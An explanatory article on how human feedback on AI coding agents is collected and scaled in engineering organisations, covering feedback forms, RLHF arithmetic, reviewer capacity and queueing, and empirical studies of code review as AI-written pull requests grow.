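# Scaling human feedback for AI systems in engineering organisations: expertise, consistency and time

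## How human feedback reaches a deployed AI system

Human feedback is any judgement a person makes about an AI system's output that someone uses to accept, change or improve that output or the system itself. Engineering organisations rely on it heavily, because a firm whose language model writes code or drafts specifications still needs people to find the model's mistakes and help stop it from repeating them. These people have limited time, mostly notice the errors their own knowledge equips them to notice, and often disagree. Most of the evidence comes from software engineering, where the tools keep a record of reviews. Some of it may not apply to fields such as structural or electrical design, where testing a corrected version can cost far more than rerunning a program.

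Human feedback usually goes to a *deployed system*, which is a model in real use together with its instructions, tools and stored context. Feedback can change any of these parts, and which part it changes largely determines how long the effect lasts.

A *correction* is feedback that states what was wrong and what should replace it. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a taxonomy drawn from 141 papers, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) class correction as instruction, because the person has to imagine a better output as well as judge the existing one. Approval only settles whether the firm may use a particular output. An engineer who clicks "reject" protects the product, but nobody can tell from the click what the system should have done. Evaluation assesses how good the system as a whole is across many outputs. Supervision means letting an agent (a model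 that works through a task in several steps, using tools) continue, stopping it or redirecting it while it is still running.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners behind 86 agent systems in production or pilot use. Of these systems, 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The survey dates from 2025 and drew disproportionately on the researchers' professional networks, so it shows how some early adopters worked and is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

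### Code review and a team of twenty

Programmers reviewed one another's code long before AI models wrote any of it. To change shared code, an author opens a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that others review before it is merged into that code. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The author or a software tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the changes and comment on particular lines. The author replies and revises. The reviewers then accept, reject or wait for another round, until somebody merges the pull request or closes it. This process grew out of code inspection, a more formal practice that required meetings with assigned roles. Reviews are meant to catch defects, spread knowledge of the code around the team and give more than one person a sense of owning it.

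In a single review, a reviewer can approve the work, make several corrections and teach the author something. When the author is an AI agent, the steps look the same, but the teaching has no obvious recipient.

The example throughout is an invented team of 20 engineers, each with 8 hours a week for review, and a coding agent that opens pull requests. Each review takes 24 minutes, or 0.4 hours, so the team's 160 weekly review hours are enough to examine 160 / 0.4 = 400 pull requests, 20 per engineer. This is the team's *review capacity*, the number of outputs a group of reviewers can examine in a given time at a given depth. Shallower reviews of 12 minutes would raise the capacity to 800, and deeper reviews of 48 minutes would lower it to 200. Eight hours is realistic, at least for one large software company, where the median developer in Newman and colleagues' survey reported 6 to 10 hours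 of reviewing a week.

Suppose one of those 400 pull requests changes how the firm's web shop takes payments. If the payment service does not respond within five seconds, the agent's code sends the request again. Retrying is usually good practice, but the reviewer knows that this service sometimes takes the money and then fails to respond, so a retry can charge the customer twice. She writes: "Do not retry this call. Put the order in the reconciliation queue; the nightly job checks whether the charge went through."

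### How much each form of feedback carries

She could have responded in other ways, and most of them would have preserved much less of what she knew.

| Form | What she does | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Rejects the pull request | 2 | 1 bit |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two versions | 2 | 1 bit |
| Rating | Gives it 2 out of 5 | 5 | 2.3 bits |
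| Ranking | Puts four versions in order | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Written comment | Explains the double charge and names the queue | No fixed number | No fixed limit |
| Edit | Replaces the retry with a call to the queue | No fixed number | No fixed limit |
| Implicit feedback | Deletes the code without a word | Depends on the interpreter | Depends on the interpreter |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each form of feedback can carry at most as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. Metz and colleagues similarly sort feedback by whether the person chooses from two options, a countable list or an effectively infinite set. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally defines a correction as a difference that the person chooses to add to the behaviour shown. The person can therefore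 reach any other behaviour, whereas someone giving a rating can only attach a number to the one shown.

These figures are maximums, and a form of feedback that can carry more information usually takes more effort to give. Singh (2026), in *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, notes that people sometimes find it easier to compare options than to judge them directly. Comparing has an even greater advantage over writing a good answer oneself. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from human judgements, treats the difference in difficulty between recognising a good answer and writing one as a main reason why comparisons work so well as training data. Collectors also discard information. Some early projects asked people to mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, which can carry up to 3 bits, but kept only which option they preferred.

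*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports a finding that labellers took about three times as long to write feedback as to give a preference label, but provided far more detail. That ratio comes from language tasks, and there is no particular reason to expect it in code review, where the reviewer has to read the whole change before giving any verdict. *LILO* (2025) tested written feedback in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good system settings in as few trials as possible. One written message per trial matched or beat methods that received several numerical or pairwise labels, though the advantage shrank as the trials went on and labels accumulated. If this holds for engineering feedback, which nobody has shown, written comments are most useful where examples are few.

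Edits and comments also record different information. If the reviewer had silently replaced the retry with a call to the queue, her edit would have shown the exact replacement but not the reason for it, and a later reader could not tell whether retries are forbidden everywhere or only for this service. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes, warns against assuming that every edit can serve as the correct answer for training. People stop editing when the text is good enough for their purpose, so an edited version may still contain errors.

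Implicit feedback takes no extra effort from the person giving it, because others infer it from ordinary behaviour. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) draws on 66,329 logged interactions in which developers at one company accepted or rejected code suggestions as they typed. Conversations need more interpretation. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) used senior engineers' ordinary chats with a coding assistant. Moving straight on to a new requirement implies approval of the last answer, while restating the old requirement in other words implies rejection. A second model read the chats and labelled each turn with a verdict, a confidence level and, for rejections, a reason, so the labels are guesses about what people meant. Silence is even harder to interpret. Metz and colleagues observe that it can be taken as agreement where people could have spoken up,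 but an engineer who says nothing may not have looked.

### Four places a correction can go

First, the reviewer's comment about the payment service can change **the single output**. The agent or a colleague rewrites the pull request, she accepts it, and the shop does not charge anyone twice. Any reviewer can do this with any vendor's model. But the effect ends at the merge. Unless something else in the system changes, next month's pull request for the refund page may well contain the same retry, and another of the 20 engineers will have to catch it, which they can do only if they know about the payment service.

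She can also put the correction into **the instructions or memory**, which is text the system reads before it starts work, such as a rules file kept with the project. One sentence about the payment service would be enough. Whoever controls the prompt can add it without access to the model's internals, and most firms make their adjustments this way. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 79% of the teams relied on writing their prompts by hand. Singh lists two related methods, hand-made rules that filter a model's inputs and outputs, and collections of vetted documents that a model must consult. Both depend on experts to write the rules or choose the documents. The limit is that somebody has to know the rule and think to write it down. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that users may not list all their preferences in a prompt, and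 may not even be aware of some of them.

A third destination is **the test set**, a collection of tasks with known requirements on which the firm tries out each version of its system. The payment case becomes a task in which the service fails to answer, and the agent fails the task if its code charges the customer again. Adding the task does not by itself improve the agent, but it lets the firm check whether a new prompt or model has brought the fault back. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones broke their workflows. Anyone who can run the system can build such a test set. *AlphaEval* (2026), for example, turned the requirements of seven companies into 94 repeatable tasks. Many firms have yet to do this. In the same project's survey of 27 companies with AI products, 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their product, and about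 a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging an update.

The last destination is **the model's weights**, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. Changing them can alter behaviour in situations that no written rule mentions. Most buyers of AI cannot do this on their own, because a firm that rents a closed model never holds the weights and can change them only through a tuning service, if the vendor sells one. Of Pan and colleagues' 20 case studies, 17 used closed models. In the survey, 70% of teams used off-the-shelf models without tuning the weights. Some chose not to tune because, practitioners said, prompting needs fewer examples and survives a change of model better. The exceptions had particular reasons. For example, one team tuned an open model for infrastructure maintenance on graphics processors that its company already owned.

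A correction can reach the model's weights through the vendor only if the vendor collects it, is allowed to use it and chooses to. For InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, OpenAI used prompts from customers of its experimental web interface, who had seen a notice about training. It left out data from customers who had built its models into their own products.

### From judgements to weights: RLHF

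The standard way to train a model's weights on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT set the pattern, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three steps.

1. Forty contractors, whom OpenAI had picked with a screening test, wrote examples of good answers. The researchers trained a language model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
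2. Contractors ranked alternative outputs from the model, on about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the researchers trained a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people would score an output.
3. The language model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

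The third step needs no human labelling, so the method gets more training out of the same human effort. In 2022, labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF has since become one part of a longer training process. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert places it alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. He credits RLHF mainly with teaching style and preferences that are hard to write down.

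Step 2 needs a rule for turning "this one is better" into a number. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every output X a score r(X) and a strength e^r(X). The probability that a person prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength, e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Dividing above and below by e^r(A) gives the logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

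Version A of the payment change retries the request, and version B uses the queue. A reward model trained on many examples where retrying was sensible might score A at 2.0 and B at 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.2) = 0.77, so the model predicts that 77% of judges would pick the retry.

The reviewer picks B. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to that verdict, which is −ln 0.23, or about 1.46. If she had picked A, the penalty would have been only 0.26. The adjustment to the scores is proportional to the error in the prediction, which is 0.77 for B and 0.23 for A, so her unexpected verdict changes the scores more than three times as much as the expected one would have. But hers is only one verdict. If the data contain many judgements on this pair and 77% of them favour A, the retry, the best-fitting gap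 between the scores is ln(0.77 / 0.23), which is again 1.2, and the reward model still scores the version that charges people twice higher.

The formula also shows why some labels are nearly worthless. If the reward model correctly gives A a 99% chance of winning, the verdict carries less than a tenth of a bit on average. Han and Goyal (2026) note in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that a human label often costs much more than another model output. They propose generating many outputs and paying people to compare only the most informative pairs. In their experiments, this got more out of each label than common ways of choosing pairs.

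The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 0.77, so the scale has no natural zero that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Lambert makes the related point that the chosen answer in a comparison need not be correct, only better than the other one shown. If both versions had retried the payment, the reviewer would still have had to choose one, perhaps for its clearer variable names. The data would then record a preference about names but nothing about the double charge.

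Other forms of feedback can also reach the weights. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes methods that learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single outputs, with no second version to compare. Edits are the most versatile form because, as Misra and colleagues show, one edit yields three training signals: the edited text is an example to imitate, the original and edited texts form a comparison in which the edited one is preferred, and the amount of editing is a quantity to minimise. Which signal works best depends on the users and the data. For instance, if people only partly repair a bad answer, imitating the result teaches the model a mediocre answer, but the comparison is still valid. In experiments with simulated users, training models on the different signals and then shifting towards whichever model drew the fewest edits did better than relying on one signal.

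The cost signal in their experiments was edit distance, roughly the number of small pieces of text that the user inserted, deleted or replaced. This is an odd measure for the payment correction, because swapping the retry for a call to the queue changes only a line or two and so counts as a small fault, while renaming a variable in forty places would count as a large one. None of the three signals includes the reviewer's reason, which is that the service may take the money and then fail to respond.

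## Reviewer time and the growth of AI output

The engineer who stopped the double charge spent about 24 minutes reading the change and writing her comment. If she had approved it at a glance, the faulty retry would have gone live, and there would have been no correction to add to a rules file or test set. Practitioners worry that such quick approvals will become more common as agents write more code. *Coding With AI* (2025), a collection of software professionals' views, describes a common expectation that reviewing code will replace writing it as the slowest step in development.

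Some people go further and argue that human feedback cannot keep up with AI output at all. The argument has three premises:

1. AI output grows faster than the number of reviewers.
2. Every output needs review by a person.
3. The time per review cannot fall far without loss.

A firm can avoid this conclusion by finding more reviewers, letting some outputs through unread (perhaps checking a sample), or having reviewers read faster.

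To refute the claim that every output needs a human reader, a firm would have to pick a class of changes that looks safe, send a random half through without human review, and find that this half did no more harm than the reviewed half. It would have to track both halves for a long time, because serious failures are often rare. For example, a payment change that charges people twice only when the payment service fails to respond could look harmless for months.

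The claim about review time is easier to test. A firm could plant known faults in pull requests and vary how long reviewers get. If reviewers with 15 minutes found as many faults as reviewers with 24 minutes, and wrote equally useful corrections, the claim would be false for that range of times.

Software firms can check the first premise mostly from counts they already have. There is good reason to expect output per author to rise. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output was estimated to require more than 24 hours of that engineer's work. The exact hours deserve little trust because they are models' guesses.

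However, the premise is slightly off target, because it should concern review capacity, which depends on hours as well as the number of reviewers. Engineers who no longer type most of their code have more time to read code. If each of the 20 engineers in the invented team reviewed for 16 hours a week instead of 8, the team's capacity would double to 800 pull requests without new hires. The argument therefore needs evidence that firms do not, or cannot, move people's time into reviewing as fast as output grows.

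### Utilisation and waiting time

*Utilisation* is the amount of review work that arrives divided by review capacity. The hypothetical team can review 400 pull requests a week. If the agent opens 320 a week, utilisation is 320 / 400 = 0.8. If it opens 640, utilisation is 1.6 and the backlog grows by 240 a week. After ten weeks, 2,400 pull requests are waiting, and the whole team would need six weeks to clear them even if the agent opened no more.

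The team could instead shorten its reviews. With 160 review hours a week for 640 pull requests, 15-minute reviews would bring utilisation down to 1, which still leaves no slack for a busy day. Returning to 0.8 would require 12-minute reviews, half the original length.

Delays become serious well before utilisation reaches 1. Pull requests arrive unevenly, and a reviewer cannot save up the quiet hour on Monday for the rush on Thursday. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from a pull request's arrival to the end of its review is the review time multiplied by a queue factor:

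1 / (1 − utilisation)

Suppose each engineer has her own queue and reviews only what lands in it. The times below count only her review hours.

| Pull requests a week, whole team | Utilisation | Queue factor | Average time to finish a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 2 | 48 minutes |
| 320 | 0.8 | 5 | 2 hours |
| 360 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 hours |
| 394 | 0.984 | 62.5 | 25 hours |
| 640 | 1.6 | None | Grows without limit |

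A 23% increase in pull requests, from 320 to 394, raises the average time to finish a review from 2 hours to 25, which is 12.5 times as long. At eight hours of reviewing a week, 25 hours takes more than three weeks.

The model assumes that pull requests arrive at random, that review times vary widely around their average, and that a single reviewer takes them in order. It also assumes that arrivals and capacity stay constant long enough for the queue to settle. At a utilisation of 0.984, settling would take years, so 25 hours is the long-run average rather than a forecast for next month.

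The wait depends most on the assumption that each change has a single reviewer. If all 20 engineers shared one queue and could each review anything, the average wait at 0.984 would be only a little over an hour of review time. Real teams are somewhere in between, because anybody can check a spelling fix but a payment change has to wait for someone who knows the payment service.

The model also assumes that nobody rushes, skips a review or turns work away, but real teams do all three. Armin Ronacher, a programmer, recommends limiting incoming work when one step becomes much faster than the next. His example is Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not yet trust. A firm can likewise give its own agents fewer tasks, though it then gives up some of the output it bought them for.

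### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of how review changes as output grows. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for the AI tools and did not limit their use.

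To estimate the tools' effect, the study compared each developer's monthly number of pull requests before and after she began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If the mandate led everybody to split their work into 10% more pull requests, for example, the subtraction removes that 10%. Because developers adopted the tools at different times, this method (a staggered difference-in-differences design) can partly separate the effect of adopting AI from whatever else happened at the company in a given month. It cannot separate that effect from other changes in a developer's habits that began in the month she adopted AI.

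The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Adopting AI raised a developer's count by about 12%, and heavier use accounted for the rest of the gain. The main estimate in He et al. puts the combined effect at a factor of 1.46, lower than the raw doubling because it removes company-wide trends. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave a smaller average effect of adoption, and one of those results was not statistically significant.

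Reviewers had to handle the whole rise in pull requests, however much of it AI caused. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, and by the end about 90% of them carried the company's label for AI-authored work. The number of developers who reviewed grew only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The amount of code each reviewer had to read grew even more, because the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

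The first premise therefore held at this company, but changes in how people and software reviewed code kept the backlog from growing without limit. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so their number roughly tripled along with the total.

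People commented on more pull requests over this period, even though the percentage that received a human comment fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. People commented on about 39 of the first 100 and about 65 of the later 310, an increase of roughly two-thirds, slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. Nearly all the other additional pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. This is a loss for a firm that wants corrections, since an approval without comment contains none.

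Waiting times follow the same pattern. He and colleagues measured how long merged pull requests took from first commit to merge. The 90th percentile rose to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell in 2026. Among pull requests that received a human comment, however, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rush. The company shortened the overall wait by sending fewer changes through careful human review, which in the queue model lowers utilisation by reducing arrivals.

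The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts), one indicator of code quality, stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week, developers who merged AI-labelled changes were more likely to open a bug fix in the same project, but they were also more likely, by almost the same margin, to open a new feature there, so they were busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs.

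This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it counts somewhat against the premise that every output needs a human reader. It does not refute that premise, because nobody chose at random which changes a human would review, so the unread ones may have been safer. Reverts also miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, outages that engineers fix in other ways, and code that works today but will be hard to change later.

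The company that He and colleagues studied was unusually favourable to growth in AI output, with enthusiastic leaders, unlimited tool budgets and many new projects. In projects created before 2022, adopting AI raised pull requests by only about 12%, an increase that was not statistically significant. The researchers consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. A firm with mostly old code might see much less pressure on its reviewers.

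### Evidence from hundreds of companies

Chen and Stratton, doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard, studied a much broader sample, using data from Jellyfish, which sells analytics on engineering work. The edition of their study that the press covered in October 2026 draws on 300 million recorded work events, such as saved code changes and pull requests, from more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. They dated each company's adoption of AI from direct measurements of tool use and from activity on GitHub, where developers store and review code. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they then compared companies before and after adoption, making use of the differences in adoption dates. He and colleagues used the same basic design, but with individual developers instead of whole companies.

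Infobae reported in *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) that lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23% after companies adopted agents. The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. Reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often. The share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%, while total employment did not change significantly.

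The first premise holds here too, but by a small margin. If 23% more pull requests are spread over 14% more reviewers, each reviewer handles only about 8% more. The queue factor shows how this small increase could still cause long delays. At a starting utilisation of 0.8, it lengthens the average time to finish a review by 46%, close to the 49% increase in time to merge that Chen and Stratton measured. The match is partly luck, since 0.8 is an invented starting point and time to merge also includes the author's revisions. The model gives a rise of 23% from a starting utilisation of 0.7 and 245% from 0.9.

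The 35% rise in comments per pull request is harder to interpret because it may include comments by AI reviewers, which made up about 23% of all review comments in the sample by March 2026. If it does, AI could account for most of the rise, and people may have written hardly more comments per pull request than before. He and colleagues excluded bot comments and found only about 9% more comments on AI-authored pull requests than on others.

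Although companies produced more code, the rate at which they closed tickets for bugs, tasks and features did not change by a statistically significant amount. The tickets also did not become larger or more complex, as UA.News' *Study* notes, so companies do not seem to have taken on bigger tasks instead.

Earlier data from the same company suggested the opposite trend in review. According to Jellyfish, a preliminary edition of Chen and Stratton's work, with 500 companies, showed no significant rise in features shipped, but pull requests in Jellyfish's own data were moving through faster. A 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, also described more pull requests and shorter times to merge. At that point fully autonomous agents accounted for less than 0.2% of pull requests, and most of the AI use analysed in the talk involved tools that a developer steers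 while working. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a developer who steers a tool has already read much of the code before requesting a review, whereas an agent working alone leaves all the reading to the reviewer. None of these studies tests that explanation directly.

Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink if AI-written code improves enough to need less checking. Their data do not show that happening yet, though adoption is recent and many of the companies are still working out how to use agents.

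### From commits to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, as far as the release of software to users. They combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because so many developers now use AI privately that a fair comparison group from the same year is hard to find.

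In the study, autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a developer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to about 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Releases, which are numbered, packaged versions of the software, rose by only 30%.

That contrast is slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect of autonomous agents on releases, because those agents cannot release software themselves. The better comparison is 140% more commits with 30% more releases, which is still a very large gap. For agents that work alongside a developer, the added gains were 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases.

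Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two inputs would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A value of 0.25 means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort.

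A small example shows what that number implies. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight (an invented split). With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (C) rises to 2.8 and human effort at the next stage (H) stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Output cannot rise by more than 26%, however much code the agents write, unless people put more effort into the next stage or that stage needs less of it.

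The model is consistent with human reviewers being the bottleneck, but testing the software, packaging it or deciding that it is ready for release could also be the bottleneck. The data do not include the hours people spent on review or on these other steps. They also leave out most software that firms build for their own use. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software, the field where generative AI has advanced furthest. A team of structural engineers may receive far fewer AI drafts than a software team and spend days on each, so little can be inferred about its utilisation from these growth rates.

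### Batching and deployment

Some in the industry think review gets blamed for delays that arise elsewhere. Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, reports that 8% of teams deploy each change independently and 92% batch their changes. It concludes that code review is the true bottleneck only for the 8%. It argues that the other teams have slower steps later in the process, such as manual testing, committee approval, or a deployment process so awkward that nobody wants to run it often. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, makes a similar case from data on 28 million automated build-and-test runs, which showed that activity on unfinished work had surged while throughput on the main version of the code was flat or falling.

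Batching can produce part of the gap that Demirer and colleagues found. If a team releases every second Friday and each release grows from 10 changes to 30, users get three times as many changes but the number of releases stays the same. Chen and Stratton's result is harder to explain this way, because they counted completed pieces of work, and those did not increase either.

But batched releases are weak evidence of where the bottleneck is. A team may release fortnightly because its customers dislike constant changes. Or a change can wait four days for review and then three more for the next release, and the batch alone does not show which step limits the total time. Octopus Deploy also has a commercial interest in the answer, as does GitLab, which sells tools for the whole process. In GitLab's survey of 1,528 practitioners, which IT Brew described in *Do AI coding tools actually make developers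 more productive?*, 85% agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck to reviewing and validating code. These are opinions, and "validating" could include a good deal of testing.

A firm could find out whether review or deployment is its slowest step by recording when each change was opened, first reviewed by a person, merged and deployed. Yeret Agility's *AI Coding Made Code Review the Bottleneck. Now What?*, a consultant's guide, recommends comparing arrivals with departures at each stage and tracking how long work has been waiting. Work piles up in front of the slowest step, so review is the limit if unreviewed pull requests accumulate while merged changes are deployed promptly, and deployment is the limit if merged changes accumulate.

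An experiment would be more convincing if a large firm gave extra reviewing hours to a random selection of teams and faster deployment to others, then compared how many finished features each group delivered. If the extra reviewing increased merged changes but not finished features, Octopus Deploy would be right about that firm. None of the studies above ran such an experiment. He and colleagues had data only up to the merge, without release records or tickets. Chen and Stratton found that merging slowed and completion stayed flat, but they could not observe what the same companies would have completed with more reviewers.

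The answer matters less for human feedback than for delivery. If the invented team deploys every two weeks, a review that takes three days longer may not hold anyone up, so its engineers can let a difficult change wait for the right person. But the team would still be short of review time, because 640 pull requests a week at 24 minutes each take 256 hours, and it has 160.

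## How closely people check when they are busy

If the invented team clears its backlog by reading less of each change, its pull requests will look the same as before. An engineer who studies the payment change for 24 minutes and one who approves it after 20 seconds both leave the word "approved", their name and the time of approval.

An *approval* is a decision to let an output through. It is good evidence about the output only if it followed an *examination*, which is a reading close enough that a fault could have changed the decision. Some of the approvals without comment that He and colleagues counted presumably followed careful reading and some did not, but the counts don't distinguish between them.

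Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the value of an approval:

P(faulty | approved) = P(approved | faulty) × P(faulty) / P(approved)

Suppose 40 of the 400 pull requests the invented team reviews in a week, or 10%, contain a serious fault. In a hurry, the team approves 36 of the faulty changes and 356 of the 360 sound ones, or 98% of the total. The chance that an approved change is faulty is then 36/392, or 9.2%, compared with 10% before review. If the team examined the changes properly and approved only 12 of the faulty ones and 342 of the sound ones, the chance would fall to 3.4%.

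The hurried team's rejections are much more informative than its approvals. It rejects four faulty changes and four sound ones, so a rejected change has a 50% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% for all changes. But the team rejects only eight changes. Even if all eight had been faulty, 32 faulty changes would remain among the 392 approved, a rate of 8.2%.

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers were careless. If only 2% of changes were faulty, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 98%. Judging reviewers requires knowing which changes were faulty, and studies of code review rarely have that information.

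### What reviewers say about their own reviews

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them with unusually heavy review loads, at a large multinational software company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. In July and August 2026 they then emailed a survey to 28,130 randomly chosen people who had recently commented on code at the company. They used 2,590 responses, a response rate of 9%, or 6% excluding people who stopped partway.

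Far fewer than 2,590 people answered any one question about workload. Only about 40% of respondents got the part of the survey on the difficulties of reviewing. Questions about change since AI went only to people who had reviewed code professionally before then, and most of them saw only a random selection of these questions, so the last two columns below are based on roughly 240 to 320 answers per row. The remaining respondents in each row reported no change.

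| Reviewer's experience | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| Found code that was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
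| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Of the reviewers, 56% also said they felt more mentally drained by code review than before (24% disagreed), and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it (19% disagreed).

The interviews suggest how these problems feed one another. One developer said of impatient authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another used to read a reliable colleague's work more lightly. He can no longer tell how much of a change the colleague has checked, so he feels he has to read everything as if an intern had written it. A third asks authors why their code does something and hears that the AI did it and they left it that way. The reviewer then has to work out what the change was for. In the survey, 56% said they now spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed.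 Authors also discuss designs with reviewers less in advance, according to 44%, with 20% disagreeing. (Those are the figures in the paper's table. Its text gives 56% and 15%, which belong to the previous question.)

Reviewers may be reading less thoroughly partly by choice. Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. An engineer who stops checking variable names and instead asks what happens when the payment service fails is making better use of her time. But if she reads only the design summary, she may miss the line of code that resends the payment request.

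Interviewees and survey respondents reported different experiences. Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments, showed less respect for their time and repeated mistakes, in one case about a month after the reviewer had blocked a similar change. Survey respondents reported all three less often than before AI. For repeated mistakes, 32% saw fewer and 24% saw more. Interviewees also criticised AI-written descriptions for leaving out why a change was made, yet 47% of survey respondents said descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, and only 20% said more often. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy reviewers run into these problems more, and that one of the projects they recruited from contained a lot of old code, which AI handles badly. If so, the interviews reflect the experience of the people a firm relies on most for review, and the survey reflects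 that of more typical developers.

All of this rests on people's perception of their current work compared with their memory of an earlier period. Those who felt overloaded may have been more eager to answer, or too busy to answer at all. Nobody measured how many faults people missed, and a reviewer can feel less thorough because the changes have grown, even if she finds as many faults as before.

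### What the review histories show

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied review behaviour using AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests, limited to projects with at least 100 stars. Of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other AI agents, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

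The figures from Duma and colleagues do not show that people have stopped looking at AI-written code. The researchers counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed because they could not tell silent approval from no review. The gap in human participation also disappeared when they compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. People visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of 9,616 agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of 5,574 human-written ones. Differences between projects evidently explain much of the low figure in the larger sample.

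Instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, made up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests and under 2% on people's. The researchers classed 66% of human comments on agents' work as direct human review, compared with 94% on people's. They sorted the comments with text-matching rules, which agreed with manual labels for 96.5% of 800 comments. But "direct human review" includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), because the researchers could not reliably separate them from real criticism. So even a written comment may not show that somebody examined the code, though an order to an agent may follow a very careful reading.

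*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether individual reviewers become less careful as they get used to AI-written code. It followed 400 people in the same dataset who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in 2025, covering 11,429 reviews in total. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed more than tripled, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes waiting and cannot show how long anyone spent reading.

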